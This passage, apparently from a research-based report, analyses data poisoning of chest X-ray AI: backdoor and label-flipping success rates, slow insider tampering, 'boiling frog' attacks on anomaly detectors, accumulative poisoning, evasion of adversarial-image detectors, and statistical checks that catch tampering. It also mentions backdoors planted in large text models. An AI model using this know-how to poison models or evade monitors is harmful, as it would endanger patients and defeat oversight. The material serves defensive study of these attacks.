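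The training method and the network made a large difference too. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. When Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as developers routinely do, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 51% and that of another from 88% to 19%. A third attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% on a more modern network. When the attacker had to guess which network the victim used, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

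These attacks were harder than most of those on chest X-rays because the attacker had to leave the labels correct and could change the pixels only faintly. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures*, a backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of the training images worked on 91.7% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger. If the training set was the usual 50,000 images, that attack also used 500 poisoned images, but its success rate was far higher. The kind of attack therefore matters at least as much as the number of poisoned images.

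| Study | Training data | Poisoned samples | Share of data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | NIH chest X-rays | Tens of thousands | 40% | 99.7% or more (best values) |
| *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* | PneumoniaMNIST | About 47 | 1% | 98.9% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 500 | 1% | 0.67% to 26% |
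| Schwarzschild and colleagues | TinyImageNet, from scratch | 250 | 0.25% | 0% to 44% |
| Souly and colleagues | Text, largest models | 250 | 0.00016% | Backdoor worked |

The success of backdoor attacks with false labels also depends on the network. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, poisoned 67 to 98 images in a flower photograph dataset, about 2% of the training data, and ran similar tests on CIFAR-10. They tried three networks and four kinds of trigger. Several combinations of network and trigger succeeded more than 60% of the time, but one network was far more resistant than the others on the flower dataset.

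Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned samples fixed while increasing the amount of clean text, but none of the imaging experiments here did the equivalent. The PneumoniaMNIST experiment shows that 47 poisoned images can be enough in a small dataset, but not that 47, or 250, would be enough among a million X-rays.

Adding clean training images may do little to weaken a backdoor, because they do not normally contain the trigger and so do not counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned images. Clean data should be more effective against label flipping, since every correctly labelled X-ray of a similar patient moves the model back towards the right answer.

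Suppose the model cannot tell a set of pneumonia X-rays apart, and a share *r* of them has a false "no finding" label. The average loss on these images is:

−(1 − *r*) ln(*p*) − *r* ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = 1 − *r*. With 180 false labels among 240 pneumonia X-rays, *r* is 0.75 and the model learns to give such images a score of 0.25. If the developer had ten times as many X-rays from the same group, the 180 false labels would affect only 7.5% of the pneumonia cases and the score would be about 0.93. A real model also learns from other patients, so its scores will differ from these, but more clean data from the targeted group should help against label flipping. The attack in Abtahi and colleagues' X-ray scenario makes the model miss pneumonia in whole demographic groups, so unless the attack relies on a trigger, 250 images among a million could easily be too few.

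### What is missing on slow poisoning

Kulkarni and colleagues added all their false labels before one training run, and Nwadike and colleagues did the same with their marked images. Neither study can show what happens when a chest X-ray model is retrained several times with a little more poison each time.

Two of the other studies come closer to testing gradual poisoning, but neither used X-rays. Souly and colleagues varied how densely and how often poisoned text appeared during one training run, which made little difference in most cases. Truong and colleagues further trained poisoned image models on a smaller, clean dataset. This made the backdoors much weaker, although one trigger still worked on one network almost 20% of the time.

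Single-run experiments are a fair guide to gradual poisoning when a developer trains a new model on the full archive each time. The model learns from whatever the archive contains at that point, so 180 false labels should do the same damage whether they arrived in one batch or over two years. Single-run results are a much weaker guide for continual learning, because the order of the data matters.

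## How do small corruptions add up when a model is retrained?

As an attacker keeps adding false labels to a training archive, their number keeps growing, but their share of the archive doesn't. The share rises at first because the older data is clean, then levels off at the share of false labels in the new data. How quickly it levels off depends mostly on how much old data the developer keeps. The damage can be greater than this share suggests if the attacker can adjust the attack in response to the model as it learns, or if radiologists repeat the model's mistakes in their reports.

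### An invented example

Suppose a group of hospitals adds 10,000 chest X-rays to its training archive each month, and 1,500 of them (15%) have a pneumonia label. One subgroup, patients under 20, accounts for 1,000 of the images and 150 of the pneumonia labels. Every month an insider changes 30 of those 150 labels to "no finding". The numbers are invented.

The 30 false labels make up 0.3% of the month's labels, 2% of its pneumonia cases and 20% of the pneumonia cases in the subgroup. The 20% figure matters most if the model can recognise the subgroup from the image. A child's chest looks different from an adult's, so a model can learn one rule for children and another for adults. If the insider instead picked patients with a particular health insurer, which doesn't show on an X-ray, the effect would be spread over all 1,500 pneumonia cases, and the relevant figure would be closer to 2%.

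Now suppose the developer retrains only on the last 12 months of images. After a year of tampering, that window holds 1,800 pneumonia cases from the subgroup, and 360 of them (20%) have a false label. Another developer keeps everything, including a clean archive of 200,000 older images with the same mix of patients. That archive contributes 3,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the subgroup, so after a year the 360 false labels are spread over 4,800 cases, or 7.5%. After *m* months the share in this second archive is:

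30*m* / (3,000 + 150*m*)

| Months of tampering | False share, last 12 months only | False share, clean archive plus all new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| 24 | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| 60 | 20.0% | 15.0% |

(Both columns give the share of the subgroup's pneumonia cases that have a false label. The 12-month window starts out full of clean images.)

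Neither column can pass 20%, because that is the share of flipped labels in each new batch. To go higher, the insider would have to flip more labels each month.

The large archive slows the attack, but the false labels also stay in it longer. If the insider stops after a year, the 360 false labels still make up 5.5% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases in the full archive after one clean year and 2.6% after five. The 12-month window contains none of them after one clean year.

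### From false labels to missed patients

Among pneumonia X-rays that the model cannot distinguish, a share *r* of false labels lowers the score from 1 to 1 − *r*, as calculated earlier. If only a share *q* of the X-rays in such a group show pneumonia, the score drops from about *q* to *q*(1 − *r*). These formulas describe the score, so a 20% share of false labels does not mean that the model misses 20% more patients.

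If the software flags a patient at a score of 0.5 or more, the newly missed patients are those whose clean score was at least 0.5 but less than 0.5/(1 − *r*). That upper limit is 0.625 with 20% false labels and about 0.54 with 7.5%. An obvious pneumonia with a clean score of 0.95 would score 0.76 with 20% false labels, so the software would still flag it.

The damage therefore falls on borderline cases, so the number of patients harmed depends on how many of the subgroup's pneumonias are borderline. Early or faint pneumonia is probably overrepresented among them, and those are the cases where a doctor would most want a second opinion. The attack in this example is also mild compared with the experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues, who flipped up to 100% of a group's pneumonia labels.

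Choosing a new threshold after each retraining would not help much. The developer normally picks one threshold for all patients, and the subgroup makes up only a tenth of them, so its lower scores barely change the threshold.

All of this assumes that the developer builds a new model from the stored data each time.

### A detector that learns a running average

The effect of memory on a slow attack can be worked out exactly for one very simple learner. Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied this learner, an outlier detector, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Detectors of this kind are common in computer security, where they can pick out malicious web requests. The detector turns each request into a point in space, keeps a running average of the points, called the centre, and flags any point more than a fixed radius from the centre. Because it adds new points to the average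 as they arrive, an attacker can try to drag the centre towards a malicious request until the detector accepts that request as normal.

The attacker's own points have to pass the detector, so each of them lies at most one radius from the centre. If the average already contains *n* points, one more can move the centre by roughly 1/*n* of a radius at most. A detector with unlimited memory gets stiffer as it goes on, since each new point counts for less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking steps, Kloft and Laskov show that *i* attack points can move the centre by a distance *D*, measured in radii, of at most:

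*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

To move a distance *D*, the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, which grows exponentially with *D*. Earlier research had found the same exponential growth. But a detector that never discards old data can't adapt when normal traffic changes.

So Kloft and Laskov looked at a detector that keeps only a fixed number of points and drops one whenever a new one arrives. Here *n* stays the same, every attack point can push equally hard, and the distance is simply:

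*D* = *i*/*n*

Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points. Moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points against unlimited memory and 1,000 against a fixed window. Moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086 against unlimited memory and 3,000 against the window.

The choice of which old point to drop made little difference. Kloft and Laskov hoped that dropping the point most similar to the new one would help, because it preserves variety in the window, but in simulations the attack still advanced in proportion to the number of points. It also advanced steadily against real web traffic, at about half the speed the formula gives.

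These results are for an attacker who supplies *every* new point. An attacker who supplies only a share ν of them faces a much harder task, because the honest points keep pulling the centre back to where it started. The further the centre has moved, the harder they pull. Leaving out a common factor of 1/*n*, the attacker's average push per step is ν radii and the honest pull is (1 − ν)*D*. The centre stops moving, on average, where the two are equal:

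*D* = ν / (1 − ν)

If an attacker controls 5% of the data, the expected displacement of the centre never exceeds about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 20% it can reach 0.25 radii, and moving the centre by a full radius requires half of the data. Most of the movement comes early; at 5%, the centre covers 61% of its eventual distance in the time it takes the window to refill once.

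The formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest points, even those that fall outside the radius after the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov dropped this assumption and added a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe earlier state if it starts rejecting too many honest points. When these false alarms are limited to 1%, an attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.063 radii on average.

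The pneumonia example levels off in a similar way, at 20%, but a developer can't use ν/(1 − ν) to work out how far a neural network will move. The detector has only one average, so every honest point helps to correct it. A neural network can learn different things about different patients, and correctly labelled X-rays of 70-year-olds do little to correct what it has learned about teenagers. Setting ν to the insider's 0.3% of all labels gives 0.003 radii, while setting it to 20% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases gives 0.25, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. The problem is worse for a backdoor, because honest images without the trigger do almost nothing to correct it.

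The proof also depends on the radius, which caps the influence of any one point. Ordinary neural network training has no such cap, and an image's influence depends on the model's weights when it is used. Finally, Kloft and Laskov assume that the average of the clean data stays the same throughout. Hospitals retrain because their patients and scanners change, so even clean data would move the model over time.

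### Boiling frogs in networks and water plants

Security researchers call this kind of slow attack a "boiling frog", after the story of the frog that stays in a pot of slowly heating water. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried it on traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few main patterns in normal traffic, and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. The attacker controlled one node and wanted to flood part of the network undetected, so for weeks beforehand it sent junk traffic to make the monitor learn to treat large swings as normal.

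On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of the floods. A single week with 4% extra traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and a week with 10% extra raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic volume by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of getting past the monitor.

The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of attacking slowly, because the slow attacker also ended with more extra traffic than the fast one. Growth of 5% a week adds up to about 16% over three weeks. A later paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, compares the two approaches and finds that slow attacks need significantly less junk traffic and take only moderately longer.

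Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, got the opposite result in an industrial setting, using data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction of the sensor readings is too far off. The operators retrain it regularly, using only readings that caused no alarm. An attacker who controls a water-level sensor could make a full tank overflow by reporting that it is nearly empty, but the detector would normally raise an alarm at the strange reading. The researchers tested whether gradual poisoning could make it accept ten such attacks from the dataset, and they gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector.

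None of the ten attacks worked at full strength. When the researchers made the false readings less extreme, four went undetected. One of those had needed no poisoning because the alarm threshold was too loose, and it failed once they tightened the threshold. The other three failed once the detector also monitored two more related sensors. On artificial signals, poisoning worked only for attacks up to a moderate size, and the largest successful attacks needed more poisoned samples than there were clean ones in the training set.

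Kravchik and Shabtai think the physics of the plant protected the detector. Water level, flow and pump state depend on each other, so a false reading from one sensor conflicts with the rest. They also suggest that the network had too few weights to learn the false pattern without getting worse on normal data. They tested only autoencoders, and only on recorded data.

Ten months later, the same two researchers and a colleague qualified that conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), which presents poisoning by the same two general methods as effective on both artificial and real plant data. The paper again assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The safest reading is that slow poisoning of these detectors is possible but depends heavily on what they measure and how much the attacker needs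 to falsify the measurements.

In the water plant, a false reading from one sensor can be checked against related sensors. A developer who looks only at a table of X-ray labels has nothing similar to check a false "no finding" against. Someone could catch the error by looking at the X-ray again.

These monitors are also a poor analogy for a chest X-ray pipeline because they screen the data they learn from. An attacker has to go slowly because a large change would set off an alarm and never reach the training set. A pneumonia model does not normally screen its own training data. If the developer rebuilds it from an archive, working slowly does not make the insider's attack more powerful, though it does make people and audits less likely to notice it.

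### Preparing a model to collapse

Poisoning a model gradually makes the attack more powerful when the model learns continuously and the attacker can watch it learn. In *accumulative poisoning*, the attacker uses many small changes to make the model fragile while keeping its accuracy roughly normal, then breaks it with a single further update.

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They first trained a network on clean data for 20,000 updates. After 1,000 more updates prepared by the attacker, it still classified 82.09% of test images correctly. One further update, on a batch of clean images, cut that to 27.66%. In a comparison without the attacker's preparation, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

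The famous figure comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the numerical updates that participants send to the server, rather than any images, and knew the state of the model at every step. An insider with a table of labels has far less access. When Pang and colleagues restricted the attacker to faint changes in the images themselves, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, even though the attacker could alter every image in the prepared batches. With only a tenth of each batch altered, accuracy fell by about 2 or 6 points, depending on the version of the attack.

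An "update" here is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen 100 images. A hospital's monthly retraining would include many updates, followed by validation. A developer who tests each model before release would almost certainly notice a fall to 28%, so the attack is dangerous mainly for systems that keep learning while in use. It also makes the model worse for everyone, whereas the insider in the pneumonia example wants it to fail for one group.

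Later work found ways to limit the damage. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) noted that the attacker tailors each poisoned image to the current model. The outputs of the current model and an older copy therefore usually differ more on poisoned images than on clean ones. The team used this difference to pick out suspicious images and correct them during training. They also tested gradient clipping, a common technique that caps the size of each update. Their CIFAR-10 model started at 86.3% accuracy in every case.

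| Defence | Accuracy after the prepared batches | Accuracy after the final batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Comparison with an older model | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The last batch lowered accuracy by 25.3 points without a defence, but by only 4.6 with clipping and 3.8 with the comparison. Anyone monitoring accuracy should have noticed the preparation in these tests, though, because the undefended model had already lost more than 10 points before the final batch. When Zhu and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to keep the gap between the models small, the attack became weaker, and under the tightest limit the last batch lowered accuracy by about 5 points instead of 30.

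The comparison needs a sufficiently old copy of the model. With one of the three networks tested, the gap was often smaller for poisoned images than for clean ones until the older copy was 28 epochs behind (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The method is also unlikely to pick out individual flipped labels, because it compares how the models respond to the image, and a pneumonia X-ray with a false label is still a genuine image.

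### Poisoning a model that is never rebuilt

In continual learning, the developer trains the model on the new data alone, so a clean archive cannot dilute the false labels. In the pneumonia example, 20% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases are mislabeled in the first update, a level that a 12-month window reaches only after a year. The model's resistance to change, rather than dilution, protects it from these labels.

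As a rough calculation, suppose each monthly update moves the model a fifth of the way towards the score that the new batch's labels imply, although real networks change less regularly. If the clean model scores the subgroup's clearest pneumonia cases at 1.0 and the poisoned labels imply 0.8, the score falls to 0.96 after one month, 0.90 after three and 0.81 after twelve. If the insider then stops, the score recovers at the same rate, to about 0.90 after three clean months and 0.99 after twelve. A model that changes more with each update learns the corruption faster and also loses it faster.

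Developers usually want some resistance to change anyway, because a network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One family of methods adds a penalty for moving the weights. At each round *t*, the developer looks for the new weights *w* that minimise:

average loss on the new data + ½ ‖*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁‖²

The second term measures how far the weights are from their previous values. The developer can make this distance count more in some directions than in others, so that some weights move freely and others hardly at all.

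Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when such a penalty can protect a model. They cite experiments published between 2020 and 2025 in which researchers planted backdoors in continually trained models or made them forget earlier tasks, and they aim to supply the missing theory. They treat the problem as a game between an attacker who corrupts some rounds and a developer who chooses the penalty. The developer succeeds if the model's error approaches that of the best possible model as the rounds go on.

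Attacks differ in how many rounds the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether the changes push the data consistently in one direction (a shift) or only add noise that averages out.

| Rounds poisoned | Size of each change | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady share | Limited | Shift | No guarantee that the model converges |
| A steady share | Unlimited | Shift or noise | No guarantee that the model converges |
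| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Converges with their defence |
| A steady share | Limited | Noise | Converges with their defence |

An insider who flips 30 labels from pneumonia to "no finding" every month makes small changes that never stop and always go in the same direction. According to Hu and Duan, a persistent malicious shift is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data. A penalty strong enough to block the poisoned data would also block genuine changes that the developer wants the model to learn.

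Rare attacks are easier to deal with, even when they are large. Hu and Duan's defence compares two successive updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier rounds, and it rejects a round that moves the model too far. A large jump can occur because a poisoned batch has corrupted a clean model or because a clean batch is correcting a model that earlier batches had poisoned. The size of the latest update alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

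The negative result shows only that in some cases no penalty of this kind can guarantee convergence. It does not establish how often an attack would succeed or how much harm it would do, and a model whose error never quite reaches the minimum could still be good. Hu and Duan also assume an attacker who knows the current model and dataset and wants to raise the overall error rather than the error in one subgroup. Their theory does not cover methods that store old examples and mix them into later training. This gap is important for hospitals, which usually have to keep their X-rays anyway and could retrain on a trusted sample of them.

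### When the model's mistakes become labels

Once a hospital uses the model in daily work, the model can add its own false labels to the attacker's, because the radiologist who writes the report may have seen its output first.

Suppose the poisoned model fails to flag a teenager's faint pneumonia. A radiologist who would have reported it without the software looks at the X-ray more quickly and writes that the lungs are clear. The labelling tool converts the report to "no finding", and the next model trains on that label. The label is wrong even though nobody tampered with the scan, the report or the signature.

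Let *h* be the number of new false labels that each false label in one month's training data causes in the next month's. It depends on how many additional patients the model misses and on how often radiologists repeat its misses. If the developer trains only on the newest month and the insider keeps adding 30 false labels, then:

false labels next month = 30 + *h* × false labels this month

If *h* is below 1, the monthly total of false labels settles at 30/(1 − *h*). If the model misses one more patient for every two false labels and radiologists repeat a third of those misses, *h* is 1/6 and the total settles at 36, only slightly more than the 30 the insider adds. If the model misses one more patient for every false label and radiologists repeat half the misses, *h* is 0.5. The total then goes from 30 to 45 to about 53 and settles at 60, or 40% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases, with half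 of the false labels coming from honest radiologists.

After the insider stops, the number of false labels is multiplied by *h* each month. At *h* = 0.5, 60 false labels become 30, then 15, then about 8. If *h* were 1 or more, they would not disappear. That seems unlikely for pneumonia, because the earlier calculation suggests that false labels mostly affect borderline cases, and radiologists will catch many of those. Training on a large archive also slows the loop, because the new labels make up only a small part of the data.

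These values of *h* are invented, and the true value will differ between hospitals. It should be lower where radiologists form an opinion before they see the software's result, and close to zero where the people who write the labels never see that result. A hospital could estimate it by having radiologists read a sample of X-rays without the software and comparing their reports with the routine ones.

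An ordinary labelling mistake or a badly chosen threshold could start the loop without an attacker. The loop can also increase false alarms, if radiologists accept them and the next model learns to raise more. It makes the damage from an attack harder to undo, because correcting every label that the insider changed would still leave the false labels that the poisoned model led radiologists to write.

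## Is slow poisoning harder to detect than one adversarial image?

Slow poisoning is harder to detect if a hospital checks only one month of data at a time. In the invented pneumonia example, 30 false labels a month are hard to tell from chance variation, while software can detect most adversarial X-rays unless the attacker designed them to evade it. But false labels accumulate and stay on file, so the hospital has years to find them, whereas the only copy of an adversarial image may be gone within minutes.

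### What each attack leaves to inspect

An adversarial image is a single file that a detector can compare with genuine X-rays, which every hospital has in large numbers. Label flipping leaves the X-ray unchanged, so to show that a label is false, someone has to check it against the original report or read the X-ray again. Otherwise the hospital can only count the diagnoses and compare the total with what it expected.

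| | One adversarial image | Gradual label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| What a detector can inspect | The pixels, and the model's internal response to them | The labels, the reports behind them, and the number of cases of each diagnosis |
| When | Just before or after the model reads the image | Any time after the label enters the training data, often months before it harms a patient |
| Baseline for comparison | Genuine X-rays | A second reading of the same X-ray, or the expected share of pneumonia |
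| What remains afterwards | The altered file, if anyone kept it | Every false label that nobody has corrected or deleted |

Whether an adversarial image is preserved depends on where the attacker altered it. If the attacker altered it before it reached the hospital's archive, the archive stores the altered version as the patient's official X-ray, probably for years. If the attacker altered it between the archive and the AI software, the archive still has the original, and the altered copy is lost unless the software stores its inputs.

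Even then, an investigator can feed the original to the same version of the model. If the model gives it a score of 0.9 and the log shows 0.1 for the day of the examination, the software probably received a different image. This works only if the hospital kept the score and the old model, and if somebody became suspicious about that patient.

False labels are easier to re-examine later than adversarial images, but harder to interpret. Honest labeling mistakes are common, so one confirmed false label is only weak evidence of an attack. One confirmed adversarial image is much stronger evidence, because a faint pattern of pixel changes that reverses a model's diagnosis is hard to explain innocently.

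### How well software finds adversarial X-rays

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the NIH images to distinguish X-rays of collapsed lungs from X-rays with no finding. They altered test images with four standard attacks that change each pixel very slightly. Every attack cut the network's accuracy from 94% to below 2%.

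The team trained four detectors on the patterns that clean and altered images produce inside the network. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On the chest X-rays, the two best detectors had AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00 against all four attacks. The other two had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.99 and did worst against the simplest attack. One of the best detectors also had an AUROC of 1.00 when the team trained it on one kind of attack and tested it on the other three.

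On everyday photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues think medical images are different because they produce fairly simple patterns inside the network. An attack disturbs those patterns well outside the diseased area, which makes it easier to detect.

One reason for caution is that the network under attack had learned little about collapsed lungs. Its AUROC on clean chest X-rays was only 0.61, despite the 94% accuracy. But *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results with a much better network, which separated pneumonia from normal X-rays with an AUROC of 0.97. Five of the paper's six detectors scored at least 0.99 against standard attacks.

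The same five detectors scored between 0 and 0.82 against an attack the researchers built to avoid detection. A score of 0 means the detector rated every altered image as *less* suspicious than every clean one. A defender who expected this could flag images that look too typical, but the attacker could presumably adjust again.

The attacker in that test knew the inner workings of the diagnostic network, which makes a large difference. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh tried ten attacks on two networks, using 200 of the NIH X-rays (*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2018). When the attacker had access to the network, the five most effective attacks cut its accuracy from just over 70% to 1% or less. When they prepared the images on one network and tested them on the other, accuracy was still between 43% and 59%, so an outsider who can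 alter only one image can't count on the attack working.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can raise far more false alarms than real ones, because adversarial images are presumably very rare. Suppose one of the 10,000 X-rays in a month is adversarial, and the detector catches 99% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will probably flag the altered image along with about 100 clean ones, and somebody has to work out which one was altered.

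### Can radiologists see the difference?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues judged the visibility of their image changes themselves and didn't test it on radiologists. They found blurring, reduced contrast and added noise mostly easy to see, while the attacks most effective against the networks were also the hardest to see.

The main human study is on mammograms, so it is only indirect evidence for chest X-rays. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained software to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms of cancer patients. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Removing cancer fooled the model far more often than inserting it did (95.5% against 65.5%).

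Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each one was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Afterwards they studied 100 altered images next to the originals and took a second test with new images. Two got better at spotting fakes, two stayed about the same and the least experienced one got worse. One of the two who improved also accepted fewer genuine mammograms as real, 49% compared with 65% before.

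These readers knew to judge whether images were real, unlike a radiologist on a normal working day. But a radiologist can catch a faint adversarial change without seeing it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the disease is still visible in such an image, so the software's output doesn't match the picture. The same mismatch occurs when a poisoned model misses a genuine pneumonia.

Two newer studies tested whether radiologists recognise X-rays that AI has generated from scratch or from another patient's image. These images are relevant to a different kind of poisoning, in which an insider adds invented patients to the training data. They are not adversarial images, because nobody made them to fool a diagnostic model.

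RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release about a paper in the journal *Radiology*, describes a test in which 17 radiologists from six countries viewed real and AI-generated images. Before they learned the study's purpose, only 41% of them remarked on the fakes. Once they knew, they told real images from ChatGPT's with 75% average accuracy. On a separate set of chest X-rays, half of them generated by a model called RoentGen, their accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more accurate.

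In July, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported lower detection rates with newer image generators in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Four radiologists identified 45.0% of the synthetic chest X-rays and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They identified 39.1% of the synthetic pneumonia X-rays. The fakes were hardest to spot when the generator had added the disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. Radiologists caught 34.0% of these, compared with 56.1% of those generated from text alone.

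An unusually high share of the images in that study, 80%, were synthetic. The radiologists didn't know this, but it may still have affected how suspicious they were. They did much better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, picking the fake in about 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital rarely has such a pair, so careful reading alone is unlikely to keep fake X-rays out of a training archive.

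None of this helps against label flipping, because the X-rays are real.

### Why a false label raises no alarm

Disagreements over labels are common in chest X-ray data, as when a reader sees pneumonia in an image labeled "no finding". In the RSNA Pneumonia dataset, for example, 30% of the X-rays that three radiologists had read still needed a senior colleague's review. Faint pneumonia is hard to distinguish from other causes of a cloudy lung, so two competent readers can label the same image differently.

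The two software tools that labelled MIMIC-CXR also disagreed about pneumonia in about 0.6% of the studies, while the insider in the example changes 0.3% of each month's labels. Even without an attack, a developer who ran two tools as a precaution and reviewed every conflict would have about twice as many to check as the insider's changes would add. If the insider changed the labels after the tools had run, the false ones wouldn't be among those conflicts.

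These figures measure disagreement. The share of labels that are wrong is harder to establish because, for most archived X-rays, nobody has recorded a better answer than the label. Peng (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models*, notes that there are few diverse, high-quality medical imaging datasets, and even fewer include expert classifications that others could reuse for training or testing.

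Suppose that honest mistakes leave a hypothetical 75 pneumonia X-rays a month without a pneumonia label, on top of the 30 that the insider changes. That gives 105 wrong labels among 8,530 X-rays that supposedly show no pneumonia. A doctor who found one couldn't tell from the image whether the error was accidental. Since accidents would outnumber the insider's changes by more than two to one, it would be sensible to correct the label without investigating further.

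If anyone confirmed that an image was adversarial, the hospital would call in its security team and look for more. A false label would get the same response only if someone noticed that there were too many false labels, or that they had something in common, such as the patient's age or the account that last edited the record.

### One month, one year and one large batch

The simplest check for too many false labels is to count the pneumonia labels. Each month the hospitals in the example add 10,000 X-rays, of which 15% normally have a pneumonia label. The insider's 30 changes lower that share to 14.7%. Whether anyone can notice a fall of 0.3 percentage points depends on how much the share varies by chance.

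The standard error measures this variation. For a true share *p* and *n* independent X-rays it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is 0.36 points, so the insider's shift of 0.3 points is 0.84 standard errors. Pooling 12 months of data gives 120,000 X-rays and a standard error of 0.10 points, so the same shift becomes 2.9 standard errors. If the insider had instead changed all 360 labels in a single month, the share would have fallen by 3.6 points.

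| | Fall in the pneumonia share | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 flips, one month | 0.3 points | 0.36 points | 0.84 |
| 30 flips a month, 12 months pooled | 0.3 points | 0.10 points | 2.9 |
| 360 flips, one month | 3.6 points | 0.36 points | About 10 |

Suppose the hospital raises an alarm whenever the share is more than two standard errors below 15%. A clean month sets off the alarm about 2% of the time, and a month with 30 flips about 12% of the time. The pooled check catches the year of tampering about 82% of the time. The single large batch is practically certain to set off the alarm.

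Spreading the flips helps the insider. The same 360 false labels stand out about 3.5 times less over 12 months than in one, because pooling 12 times as many X-rays increases the random variation in the count by the square root of 12. But if the insider keeps flipping 30 labels a month, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of months. The expected fall reaches two standard errors after 6 months and three after 13. By then the insider has changed 390 labels, and a developer who retrains on the last 12 months already has the full 20% of false labels in the subgroup.

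A month with a share of exactly 14.7% is about 1.42 times as likely if the insider is at work as if nothing has changed, so one such month gives almost no reason for suspicion. If the months are independent, these ratios multiply, and 12 such months together are roughly 70 times as likely under the attack.

Attacks are presumably rare, so even a factor of seventy leaves the probability of one low. If the hospital had put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 before looking at the data, it should now put it at about 6%. That is enough to justify checking some labels but far too little to accuse anyone, and the estimate doesn't account for any of the innocent reasons why the pneumonia share might have fallen.

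The figure of 2.9 also assumes that the hospital knows the normal share is 15%. In practice it has to estimate that share from older data, which adds uncertainty. If it uses the clean archive of 200,000 X-rays from the example, the pooled fall is 2.3 standard errors. If it compares the poisoned year with one clean year of 120,000 X-rays, the fall is 2.1. If the older data already contain some of the insider's false labels, the fall is smaller still.

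The signal is also weaker when several images share a report. If each report covered about 1.7 images, as in MIMIC-CXR, 120,000 images would provide only about 70,000 independent labels, and the 2.9 would drop to about 2.2 even with a perfectly known baseline.

### How the seasons hide the signal

So far the true share of pneumonia has stayed at 15% all year, but in practice pneumonia is more common in winter. The seasonal figures that follow are invented to illustrate a real problem.

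Suppose the true share of pneumonia cases varies smoothly between 18% in January and 12% in July, averaging 15% over the year. A hospital that ignores the seasons and compares its X-rays with that average will get a false alarm every summer, because the pooled share from April to September is about 13.1%, nearly 13 standard errors below 15%, even without an attacker. It will also miss the attack every winter, because the share from October to March is about 16.6% even with the insider at work, which is too far above 15% for anyone to look for missing pneumonia cases.

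Comparing whole years, or each month with the same month a year earlier, removes the seasonal pattern but not other differences between years. A mild winter or a change in which patients get an X-ray can also lower the share by 0.3 points, which would look just like a year of the insider's work.

If the true share varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the fall has to stand out from both kinds of variation:

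signal = fall / √(standard error² + σ²)

| σ (invented) | 30 flips a month, 12 months pooled | 360 flips in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
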